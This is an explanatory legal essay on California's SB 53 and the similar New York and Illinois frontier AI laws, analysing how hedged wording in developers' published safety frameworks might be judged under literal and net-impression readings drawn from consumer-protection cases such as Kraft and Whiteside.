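# Net-impression and literal readings of hedged frontier AI safety frameworks

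## What do state frontier AI laws require of a published safety framework?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It typically covers which dangerous abilities the developer looks for, how it tests for them, and what it does when it finds them. Companies began writing frameworks voluntarily, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish and follow one, and has forbidden misleading statements about it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

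Frameworks contain many hedges, which are words such as "may", "aim to" and "where appropriate" that weaken a statement or leave room for choice. How much a framework binds its developer depends on how one reads those words. A literal reading gives every hedge its full effect and holds the developer only to what the words strictly require. US consumer-protection law instead judges commercial statements by their net impression, which is the overall message a reasonable reader takes from the whole statement in context. The two readings can give opposite answers about the same sentence, and California's statute contains no rule for choosing between them.

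### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first prominent framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A company that didn't follow its framework in those years risked criticism, and perhaps a claim under general consumer or securities law, but no US statute required it to have a framework or follow one.

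California's first attempt to change this was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required much more than a document: developers would have had to build in a full shutdown capability, have safety protocols in place before training began, and undergo annual independent audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

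Amendments also narrowed that bill as it moved through the legislature. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis that legislators had in September 2025, the amendments removed an audit requirement due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue above which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. They also added an exception for good-faith statements to the ban on misleading statements. The office of the Governor of California (2025) announced the signing on September 29, 2025.

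The official record of California's SB 53 contains language that supports each reading. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, found that not all of them reported enough, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". It also directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which helps anyone who wants to hold a developer to more than the literal words. But the committee's analysis described the bill as "very light-touch" and noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

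The second description fits the operative text better. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies check the companies' claims. The law's modest demands probably helped it pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared state bills through June 2026 and found that the most demanding proposals had failed and that those mirroring industry practice had become law.

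### The text of SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train, or set out to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

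The central provision is *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in Public.Law's copy. Under it a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

1. bringing national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
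3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deciding to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs fresh disclosures;
7. securing the weights of unreleased models (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against theft or tampering;
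8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company internally so that these processes happen;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The list sets the topics a framework must cover and lets the developer decide what to say about each. The statute uses the verb "approaches", and the Assembly committee took the bill to require an explanation of "whether and how" developers assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could satisfy the fifth item by disclosing that it rarely uses outside assessors. There is presumably some minimum, because the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a document made up entirely of good intentions would hardly be a protocol. But the definition gives little basis for objecting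 to any one hedged sentence in an otherwise detailed document.

The words "implement" and "comply with" make whatever the developer has written legally binding, which voluntary publication never did. No agency drafts the text or approves it beforehand.

No agency approves changes to the framework. The developer must review it at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", a hedge in the statute itself. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The section sets no standard for the justification and does not forbid changes that weaken the framework. Because the developer has 30 days to publish, the framework on its website may temporarily lag behind the one it uses.

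Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators, and the other steps it took "to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework" for that model. All this can go into the system card, the long technical document that developers usually publish with a model. The last summary matters most here because, to write it, a developer has to decide what its framework required and tell the public what it did to meet those requirements. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public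 safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about implementing or complying with its framework. In consumer law, a statement is material if it is likely to affect the decisions of the people it is addressed to. Neither ban covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

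*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, in Public.Law's copy, sets the penalties. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a compliant document, breaks the ban on misleading statements, fails to report a safety incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, but the chapter doesn't specify how to count violations, and a lapse that recurs with every model might count several times. The first part of the ban covers every frontier developer, but the penalty section names only large ones, so a smaller developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law without incurring this penalty.

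An Attorney General can compare a framework with a transparency report without inside information, but finding out whether a test took place is harder, so the act relies partly on employees. It protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report violations to the Attorney General, including breaches of the developer's own framework. The act's duties also add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". California's Unfair Competition Law, the state's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, therefore still applies to AI developers.

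### New York and Illinois

As the Future of Privacy Forum described the 2025 bill, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer could not weaken that standard by hedging the language of its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster compared the amended act with California's law in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and found that the two "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports". The firm's list of duties under the amended act includes no bar on deployment. The amendment also reduced the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later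 one.

Illinois was the third state to enact such a law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's ten subjects, duty to comply and ban on misleading statements almost word for word.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
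|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who may sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
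| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a single standard. Levi and colleagues call them part of an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states. "Patchwork" is a fair description of the rules on incident reporting and registration. For the framework itself, "national standard" is closer, because one document can serve in all three states and a court's reading of "comply with" in one state would influence courts in the others.

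For hedged wording, the relevant difference between the state laws is who can review a framework before a court does. New York has created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee its law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* notes that this office has broad power to make rules, which California's agency lacks. The rules may add reporting or publication requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could perhaps use its rulemaking power to ask developers to explain what they mean by a phrase such as "where appropriate".

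From 2028, Illinois requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to report whether it has "substantially complied" with the section that contains the framework duty, and to describe any material deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. To report on compliance with a sentence, an auditor must first decide what the sentence requires, so auditors may have to choose between the literal reading and a fuller one before any judge does. Illinois's ban on misleading statements has no delayed start date, so it appears to apply from January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect, a year before the framework duty begins.

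### No federal law has displaced the state laws

As of early December 2026, all three laws stand. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, but Congress has passed no such law. The main federal attempts at preemption over the past year have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (November 29, 2026).

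An executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the California and New York laws could be "prime targets". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. No court had ruled on the commission's theory by the end of November.

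A draft U.S. House bill of June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*). A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on July 23 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills to clear committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

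The most important bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those areas make up most of what the three state laws cover. One of the bill's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since called for a version that lets more protective state laws stand. Even the original text would preserve generally applicable law. If that clause survived, state consumer-protection law, which applies the net-impression test, would probably still cover a developer's statements about safety even if Congress overrode the framework statutes.

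### The developer writes the rule

A hypothetical developer could write in its framework either "we will test every model" or "we aim to test models where appropriate". Either sentence says something about how the developer approaches assessing its models, which is all that the list of ten subjects requires. The developer might then fall behind schedule and release an untested model.

If the framework contains the first sentence, the company has clearly failed to comply with its framework, and the California Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties. If the company says in its transparency report that it followed the framework, it has also made a false statement.

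A literal reader finds nothing to enforce in the second sentence. The company may well have aimed to test the model and run out of time. Or it may have decided that testing was not appropriate, and the sentence gives no one else a say in that decision. A reader concerned with net impression would want to see the rest of the document first. If the framework describes the company's testing methods at length and sets risk thresholds that nobody could apply without running tests, a reasonable person might well conclude that the company tests any model that could be dangerous. That conclusion would be wrong, and the framework would have led the reader to it.

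The conduct is the same in both versions, but on a literal reading the developer that promised less has broken no rule, so a developer can improve its legal position by changing "will" to "aim to" without changing what it does. The 30-day rule lets it make that edit at any time if it publishes the new text and gives a reason. The edit may not protect it from the ban on misleading statements, because a literally true sentence can still mislead.

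## How does the net-impression test work?

The net-impression test comes from advertising law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without defining deception, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the courts worked out a definition case by case. The FTC (1983) summarized those cases in a letter to Congress known as the Policy Statement on Deception. Two commissioners dissented from the letter, but it is still the standard account, and the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) repeats the test.

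Under the policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and does so on a material point. The FTC first works out what claims a statement conveys, then asks whether those claims are likely to mislead, and finally asks whether they matter to the people who receive them.

### The three steps

An express claim is stated directly, as when a developer writes "we test every model before release". To find implied claims, the FTC looks at the whole document, which phrases appear next to each other, the nature of the claim and the kind of transaction. A literal reader of a framework considers each statement separately, but the FTC examines "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", a phrase it took from a 1963 court decision.

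A company can also deceive people by omission, if its true statements lead them to expect something false and it leaves out a fact that would have corrected them. It has to disclose what people need to avoid misunderstanding what it has already told them, but not everything they would find useful. Most objective claims also imply that the company has some basis for making them, so a company that makes such a claim without any basis deceives its audience about having one.

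At the second step, the FTC doesn't have to show that the claim actually misled anyone. It considers how a reasonable person would probably understand the claim, and a company isn't responsible for every odd interpretation. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough. If a company addresses a particular group, the FTC judges the claim by how that group would understand it, so it matters who reads frameworks.

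Hedges and disclaimers matter at this step, but the older cases the FTC cites reach different conclusions about them. Listerine's maker said the mouthwash did not absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer colds. The FTC held that this pro forma disclaimer didn't correct the message that Listerine prevents colds. But in 1976, a federal appeals court reversed the agency for insisting that no qualifying language could make the slogan "Instant Tax Refund" acceptable. The agency also once accepted a fine-print note because the qualification was "of only limited relevance". So a qualification can work if people notice it and it tells them what they need to know.

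Materiality, the last step, is often the easiest to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. Most disputes about a safety framework would therefore concern what the document conveys and whether that is misleading.

### Kraft and the five ounces of milk

In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Flaum (1992) went almost word by word through the FTC's reading of a cheese advertisement. In the early 1980s Kraft was losing market share to imitation cheese slices, whose makers advertised them as cheaper and equally nutritious. Kraft responded with a campaign explaining that its Singles cost more because each slice took five ounces of milk to make. This was true, but processing removes about 30% of the milk's calcium, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Singles did.

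In one television version of the Kraft Singles ad, a mother admits she thought of skimping. She says imitation slices "use hardly any milk", but "Kraft has five ounces per slice". She adds, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow." On screen, milk fills a glass to a five-ounce mark. The FTC found that the ad implied that a slice contains as much calcium as five ounces of milk and that Singles contain more calcium than most imitation slices. Both claims were false, though the ad stated neither explicitly.

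Net impression is a judgment about the whole, but whoever makes it still has to show which parts produced the impression. The commissioners traced the claim about milk to the word "has", the repetition of the exact amount, the word "so" linking milk to calcium, and the picture of the glass. They refused to find the claim about imitation slices in a companion ad, set at a school photo session, because that ad neither mentioned imitation slices nor prompted viewers to compare.

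During the campaign, Kraft had changed "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces" in January 1986, and in March 1987 it had added a caption disclosing that a slice has 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk. The administrative law judge who first heard the case found the changes confusing, inconspicuous, and too weak to dispel the impression. The Commission upheld that decision with some modifications, and the appeals court enforced the resulting order. Replacing "has" with "is made from" is much like replacing "will" with "aim to" in a framework. The new sentence is easier to defend word by word, but the material around it can still convey the old message.

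On appeal, Kraft argued that it was illogical to call a literally true ad deceptive. Judge Flaum answered that "even literally true statements can have misleading implications". The average shopper doesn't know that processing removes calcium and so assumes that the calcium in the milk ends up in the cheese. Someone reading a framework is in a similar position if the developer often decides that a test isn't "appropriate" and the reader can't know this.

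Kraft mainly argued that the court should require surveys or other outside evidence whenever the FTC alleges an implied claim, because five commissioners can't tell what ordinary viewers take from an ad. The court refused. Implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible, and the FTC may rely on its own reading when a claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". When the agency can't confidently tell what an ad implies from the ad alone, it turns to outside evidence: surveys, tests of the ad on consumers, consumer testimony or expert opinion. The judge did concede that Kraft had a strong case as a matter of policy, and that commentators had made "a compelling argument" for using outside evidence as the general rule.

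The court gave the FTC that latitude partly because of the agency's experience with advertising. Judges lack that experience, and in suits under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that companies use against competitors' false advertising, they generally want outside proof of an implied claim. An attorney general who sues over a framework would also have to persuade a judge, and judges are much less familiar with safety frameworks than with advertisements. A careful attorney general would probably bring a survey or an expert, at least where the alleged message depends on several passages read together.

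### Accurate fine print on the back of a check

The other leading case involved a disclosure that was accurate and complete. Between January 1999 and mid-2000, four related internet companies mailed about 4.4 million solicitations to individuals and small businesses. Most contained a $3.50 check attached to a form that looked like an invoice, with columns for an account number and a "discount taken". Small print on the back disclosed that anyone who cashed the check agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet access. At least 225,000 recipients cashed it, and the companies added $19.95 or $29.95 a month to their phone bills, though fewer than 1% of these recipients ever logged on.

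In *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com LLC*, Judge O'Scannlain (2006) held that a solicitation can mislead "by virtue of the net impression it creates" despite truthful disclosures. The front of the mailing looked like a small refund, and few recipients would look for a contract on the back. The court thought the mailing so clearly deceptive that it upheld judgment for the FTC without a trial on that question. The FTC had sued directly in court, so the judges were not deferring to an agency decision, as the judges in *Kraft* had.

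The companies had commissioned a study in which 87.9% of 256 participants understood the terms on the back, but those participants had read the terms. Judge O'Scannlain gave the study no weight because it showed only that people can understand fine print when someone draws their attention to it. A developer that surveyed readers about the meaning of "where appropriate" would face the same objection if it showed them the phrase by itself.

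*Kraft* is a closer precedent than *Cyberspace.com* for a critic of hedged frameworks. In *Cyberspace.com*, the companies put the truth in small type on the back. A framework's hedge is usually in the same sentence as the promise and in the same size type, so a developer can fairly argue that nobody who read one could have missed the other. In *Kraft*, the misleading impression came from how the prominent parts of the ad fitted together.

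Section 5 and California's SB 53 also treat good faith differently. Judge O'Scannlain cited earlier authority that good or bad faith does not affect liability under Section 5, whereas SB 53 has a good-faith exception. The same sentence in a framework could therefore be deceptive under Section 5 without violating SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

### The state versions

State attorneys general enforce both the frontier AI laws and their own states' consumer-protection statutes. Courts in those states have adopted much the same test in different words.

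California courts ask whether a statement is likely to deceive. Judge Gould (2024), in *Whiteside v. Kimberly Clark Corp*, explained that the state's Unfair Competition Law and related statutes cover even true statements if they have a "capacity, likelihood or tendency to deceive or confuse the public". The plaintiff must show that the statement would probably mislead a significant portion of the public or of the consumers the company targeted, not just a few careless readers. The courts usually treat this as a question of fact, so judges rarely dismiss a case before the parties have gathered evidence.

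New York's highest court set the state's standard in *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995). An act is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead a reasonable consumer acting reasonably under the circumstances", which is almost the FTC's wording. The test is objective, so the company's intentions don't determine whether an act is deceptive.

In *Aspinall v. Philip Morris Companies, Inc* (2004), buyers of Marlboro Lights sued over the cigarettes' description as "light" and "low tar". The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court described deceptive conduct as having "a tendency to deceive" and held that a half-truth can qualify, as can a literally true advertisement that misleads by omission. The New England Biz Law Update (2004) complained that a "flood" of class actions would follow. The rule has lasted, though. In March 2026, in another suit against Philip Morris,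 a Massachusetts appellate court held that a jury's rejection of the plaintiff's fraud claim did not rule out liability under the consumer statute. The National Law Review points out that the statute requires no proof of falsity, intent to deceive or reliance.

Washington's test is whether a practice has the capacity to deceive a substantial portion of the public. Judge Melnick (2018), in *State v. LA Investors*, applied that standard to the mailers of a company that traded as Local Records Office. The court held that the trial judge had properly decided the question as a matter of law, without a trial. Midpage's *State Of Washington v. LA Investors, LLC* lists *Cyberspace.com* among the authorities for its net-impression rule. The court also upheld a separate civil penalty for each mailer, which is relevant here because SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations.

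Washington's courts have also limited the test on First Amendment grounds. The state sued TVI over the net impression of marketing that mixed the company's own business with requests for charitable donations, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than ordinary advertising. According to Law.co's *State v. TVI, Inc*, the state's Supreme Court affirmed a ruling that sent the case back for dismissal. A developer could try a similar argument, since a safety framework is partly a contribution to public debate.

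### Two rules for ambiguous statements

Many hedged sentences have two reasonable meanings, one that fits what the developer does and one that doesn't. Consumer law has two rules for such sentences, and they can lead to opposite results.

Under the FTC's rule, if a statement conveys more than one meaning to reasonable people and one of those meanings is false, the seller is "liable for the misleading interpretation". This applies even when the main message is accurate and only a secondary one is false.

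Federal judges applying California law have developed another rule for packaging. If the front label is ambiguous, they expect a reasonable shopper to check the rest of the package. In the Ninth Circuit's *Moore v. Trader Joe's Co* (2021), shoppers complained that a jar labeled "100% New Zealand Manuka Honey" contained only 57.3% to 62.6% honey from manuka flowers. The court found that "100%" could mean that the product was entirely manuka honey, that bees had made all of it from manuka nectar, or that all of it came from New Zealand. A reasonable shopper would need more information to choose among these meanings, and that information was available. People know that nobody can control where bees forage. The honey cost $1.59 an ounce, compared with $21.55 for one that was 92% manuka. The label also carried a grade of "10+", which is low on a scale from 5+ to 26+. The court affirmed the dismissal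 of the case.

In *McGinity v. The Procter & Gamble Co* (2023), Judge Gould extended this reasoning to a shampoo called "Nature Fusion", whose front label showed an avocado on a green leaf. The name might have meant a mixture of natural and synthetic ingredients, a mixture of natural ones, or something else, so he looked at the back of the bottle. It listed many synthetic ingredients, which ended the case.

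A survey of more than 400 consumers, commissioned by the plaintiff's lawyers in *McGinity*, shows how much the two rules differ. Looking only at the front of the bottle, 49.1% took "Nature Fusion" to mean that the product contained only natural ingredients, and 69.2% took it to mean a mix of natural and synthetic ones, so some evidently agreed with both. Judge Gould treated the split as confirmation that the label was ambiguous, which helped the company. Under the FTC's rule, the 49.1% would have helped the plaintiff, because it is well above a significant minority. The plaintiff might still have lost, because the FTC also considers the whole package and the survey left out the back.

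After *McGinity*, it seemed that sellers could easily defend a label by finding a second meaning, calling the label ambiguous, and pointing to the fine print. A year later, *Whiteside* took away much of that defense. Kimberly-Clark sold baby wipes as "plant-based" although they contained synthetic ingredients, and it argued that the phrase could mean either mostly or entirely plant-based. Judge Gould, who wrote both opinions, held that a label is ambiguous only when reasonable consumers "would necessarily require more information" before concluding that it makes a particular claim, so having two possible meanings is not enough. A parent could reasonably take "plant-based" to mean entirely plant-based, so the court revived the claims about those packages.

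Some of the packages had an asterisk after "plant-based wipes" and the words "70%+ by weight" elsewhere on the front. The court rejected the claims about these packages. It reasoned that the asterisk alone put shoppers on notice of some qualification, and that a shopper who wanted to know more could read the back of the package.

Commentators disagree about where this leaves the law. The Daily Journal's *The Ninth Circuit’s ‘ambiguity’ rule just became even more ambiguous* (2024) argued that *Whiteside* had muddied a rule that *McGinity* made clear. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2024), in *“plant-based” is plausibly misleading without qualification*, made the more basic objection that consumer-protection statutes don't contain the word "ambiguous". Tushnet (2025), in *ambiguity in consumer class actions v. the Lanham Act*, described a case that the change affected, about cosmetics that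 supposedly gave 24 hours of sun protection. The trial court had dismissed it because the front label "could mean any number of things", and the appeals court sent it back after *Whiteside*.

The newest decision narrows the sellers' defense further. Target sold sheets labeled as 800 thread count, but a laboratory counted 288. The trial court dismissed the case, reasoning that nobody can weave cotton that finely, so no reasonable shopper would have believed the label. Judge De Alba (2026) reversed the dismissal in *Panelli v. Target Corporation*, holding that a court must find a label ambiguous before it considers outside context, and that a number like 800 isn't ambiguous. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), writing from the defense side, concluded that arguments from context had become "more precarious".

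Sellers still tend to win when the qualifying words are on the front of the package. In December 2025 a divided Ninth Circuit panel affirmed the dismissal of a suit over "Air Fried" potato chips that the maker had also deep-fried in oil. Tushnet (2025) reported in *9th Circuit chips away at consumer protection again* that the front of the bag also carried the words "Kettle Cooked Air Finished", which the majority took to describe both processes. The dissenting judge objected that reasonable consumers are not "judges parsing labels with technical precision" (quoted in the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit finds air fried label not deceptive, affirms dismissal*). The decision isn't precedent, but hedged frameworks are more like the bag of chips than the shampoo.

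### What each rule would mean for a framework

In the earlier hypothetical, a developer writes "we aim to test models where appropriate" in a framework otherwise full of detail about testing, then releases a powerful model without testing it.

Under the FTC's rule, the dispute would be about what reasonable readers took the document to convey. If a third of them concluded that the developer tests any model that could be dangerous, and the rest noticed the hedge and concluded that it tests when it chooses to, the developer would be responsible for the first group's impression. The hedge would still count as evidence, since it makes readers less likely to conclude that every such model is tested, but the developer couldn't win merely by showing that its own reading was also reasonable. To be safe from liability, a developer would have to state when it doesn't test.

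Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, a court would ask whether a reasonable reader would necessarily need more information before concluding that the developer had promised to test. It would probably find that they would, because "where appropriate" leaves open who decides and by what standard. The court would then look at the rest of the framework. In the honey and shampoo cases, the seller won because the rest of the package or the surrounding facts answered the shopper's question. A framework has no ingredient list, and its other sections can support either reading. The claim against the developer fails if a later section describes when the developer skips testing. But if the later sections describe many tests and never mention an exception, they support the reading that the developer tests.

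The Ninth Circuit's rule therefore differs from a literal reading. It requires a court to consider more of the document, which could hurt the developer if the framework is detailed. The Ninth Circuit's and FTC's rules are likely to give different answers when the rest of the framework is inconclusive. The FTC's rule would then hold the developer to the misleading meaning if enough reasonable readers took it. A court following the asterisk ruling in *Whiteside* could instead hold that the hedge had put readers on notice and that they were unreasonable to assume a firm promise.

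How much the asterisk ruling helps a developer depends on how informative the developer's hedge is. "70%+ by weight" gives the shopper a number, whereas "where appropriate" signals a qualification of unknown size, consistent with testing every model or almost none. The FTC's 2015 statement requires a company to disclose qualifying information "prominently and unambiguously" where it is needed to prevent deception. A hedge in the middle of the sentence is prominent enough, but hardly unambiguous. A developer would reply that the hedge is part of the claim and doesn't correct anything, so there was never an unqualified promise. That reply is good when the sentence stands alone, but weaker when the surrounding pages imply such a promise. The FTC and the juice company POM Wonderful had already fought over this kind of problem with hedged health claims before the agency issued that statement.

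Developers also describe their safety practices outside their frameworks. If a company announces on its blog that it tests its models before release, but only its framework contains the hedge "where appropriate", the announcement works like the front of a package and the framework like the back. California courts don't let a seller use the fine print to take back a claim made on the front. The FTC has been moving in the same direction. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, in a recent case about subscriptions the agency applied the net-impression test to the customer's whole path from first offer to recurring charge, not just to a single ad.

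A developer should also be cautious about relying on the packaging cases in California. They govern when a federal judge may dismiss a private plaintiff's complaint before trial. An attorney general can sue in state court, where the Ninth Circuit's reading of California law is persuasive but not binding. In *Panelli*, the state filed a brief supporting the shopper and warned that the trial court's approach would punish a retailer for advertising 288-thread sheets as 500-thread but not as 800-thread.

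## Does the test decide what a developer must do, or only what it may say?

Courts use the net-impression test to determine what a statement leads people to believe. Whether the test also determines what a developer must do depends on the claim. California's Attorney General could bring three kinds of claim over a hedged framework. The first, under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, is that the developer misled the public about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. The second, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that the framework itself deceives people. The third, under SB 53's duty to comply, is that the developer didn't do what its framework requires.

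The net-impression test fits both deception claims because they turn on how a statement affects its readers. A compliance claim is about what a rule requires, and courts have other methods for interpreting rules.

### Three claims over one framework

The ban on misleading statements clearly covers a transparency report in which a developer says it followed its framework. It also covers statements about the developer's "management of catastrophic risk" (quoted from Public.Law's copy). A framework describes that management, so a misleading sentence in the framework probably breaks the ban too.

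SB 53 doesn't define "misleading", but it bans "false or misleading" statements, and the word "misleading" would add nothing if the ban covered only false ones. California courts already apply the Unfair Competition Law, which is also in the Business and Professions Code, to true statements that are likely to deceive. A court would most likely read "misleading" in SB 53 the same way.

The Unfair Competition Law applies to the framework as a business's description of its own conduct. In *Zhang v. Superior Court*, Justice Corrigan (2013) considered a similar claim about insurance. Yanting Zhang, whose commercial property had burned, alleged that her insurer advertised timely coverage when it had no intention of paying what claims were worth. The insurer replied that she was really complaining about how it handled claims. It argued that every insurer at least implies that it will pay what it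 owes, so any customer with a complaint about a claim could sue for false advertising. The California Supreme Court let her case proceed despite this argument.

A developer would probably make the same argument as the insurer in *Zhang*, since every framework implies that its developer will follow it. After that decision, the overlap between breaking a framework and misleading people about following it is a poor reason to dismiss a case, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the framework was likely to deceive.

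A compliance claim does not require anyone to have read the framework. If a technical appendix commits the developer to changing certain passwords every 90 days and the developer forgets, it has broken its duty to comply without misleading anyone.

| | Ban on misleading statements | Unfair Competition Law (deception) | Duty to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the court asks | Did a statement mislead on a material point? | Is the framework likely to deceive? | Did the developer do what its framework requires? |
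| Who may sue | Attorney General, for the penalty | Public prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who lost money or property | Attorney General, for the penalty |
| Good-faith exception | Yes | No | No |
| Main remedy | Up to $1 million per violation | Injunction or restitution | Up to $1 million per violation |

### How would a court decide what a hedged sentence requires?

SB 53 contains no instructions for reading a framework, so a court hearing a compliance claim would have to take a method from another area of law.

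It would probably begin with the plain meaning of the words. This helps the developer, because "aim to" ordinarily means less than "will". But plain meaning differs slightly from the literal reading, because people ordinarily understand a sentence in its context. A hedge that looks unlimited by itself may look narrower beside the detailed procedure that follows it.

A developer might prefer the four-corners rule, which courts apply to consent decrees (court orders that settle a lawsuit on terms both sides accept). The leading case began in 1920, when the US government accused the five largest meatpackers of trying to monopolize much of the country's food supply, and the packers settled the same day. The decree barred Armour, one of the five, from dealing in a long list of groceries or owning any interest in a company that did. About fifty years later, the bus company Greyhound bought a majority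 of Armour's stock. Greyhound also ran workplace canteens and bus-station restaurants, and the government argued that the purchase defeated the decree's purpose of separating meatpackers from the retail food business.

In *United States v. Armour & Co* (1971), Justice Marshall wrote for a 4–3 majority that ruled for Greyhound. The majority held that a decree barring Armour from owning a food retailer didn't stop a food retailer from owning Armour. Marshall wrote that a court must find the scope of a decree "within its four corners", not in what would satisfy one side's purposes.

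Marshall's reasons for the rule mostly don't apply to a framework. A consent decree is a compromise between opponents, so it has no single purpose that a court could use to fill the gaps. The defendant also gave up its constitutional right to a trial only on the terms it signed. A developer chooses every word of its framework without negotiating with anyone, gives up no trial, and must comply because the legislature requires it.

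One part of Marshall's method would still be useful. He noticed that one paragraph bound the packers' "successors and assigns" while another, about the packers' stockholders, did not. Since the parties evidently knew how to use the phrase, he treated its omission as meaningful. If a framework uses "we will" in the section on protecting model weights and "we aim to" in the section on outside testing, a court could conclude that the developer meant the difference. That reading would protect the developer where it hedged, but make it harder to claim flexibility where it wrote "we will". The four-corners rule would also exclude blog posts and interviews, which a court judging net impression may consider.

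Contract law has a rule that better suits a framework written by the developer. When a contract's meaning remains uncertain, courts interpret it against the side that wrote it, because that side could have been clearer and the other had no chance to ask. California's Civil Code includes this rule as a last resort, for when its other rules don't settle the meaning.

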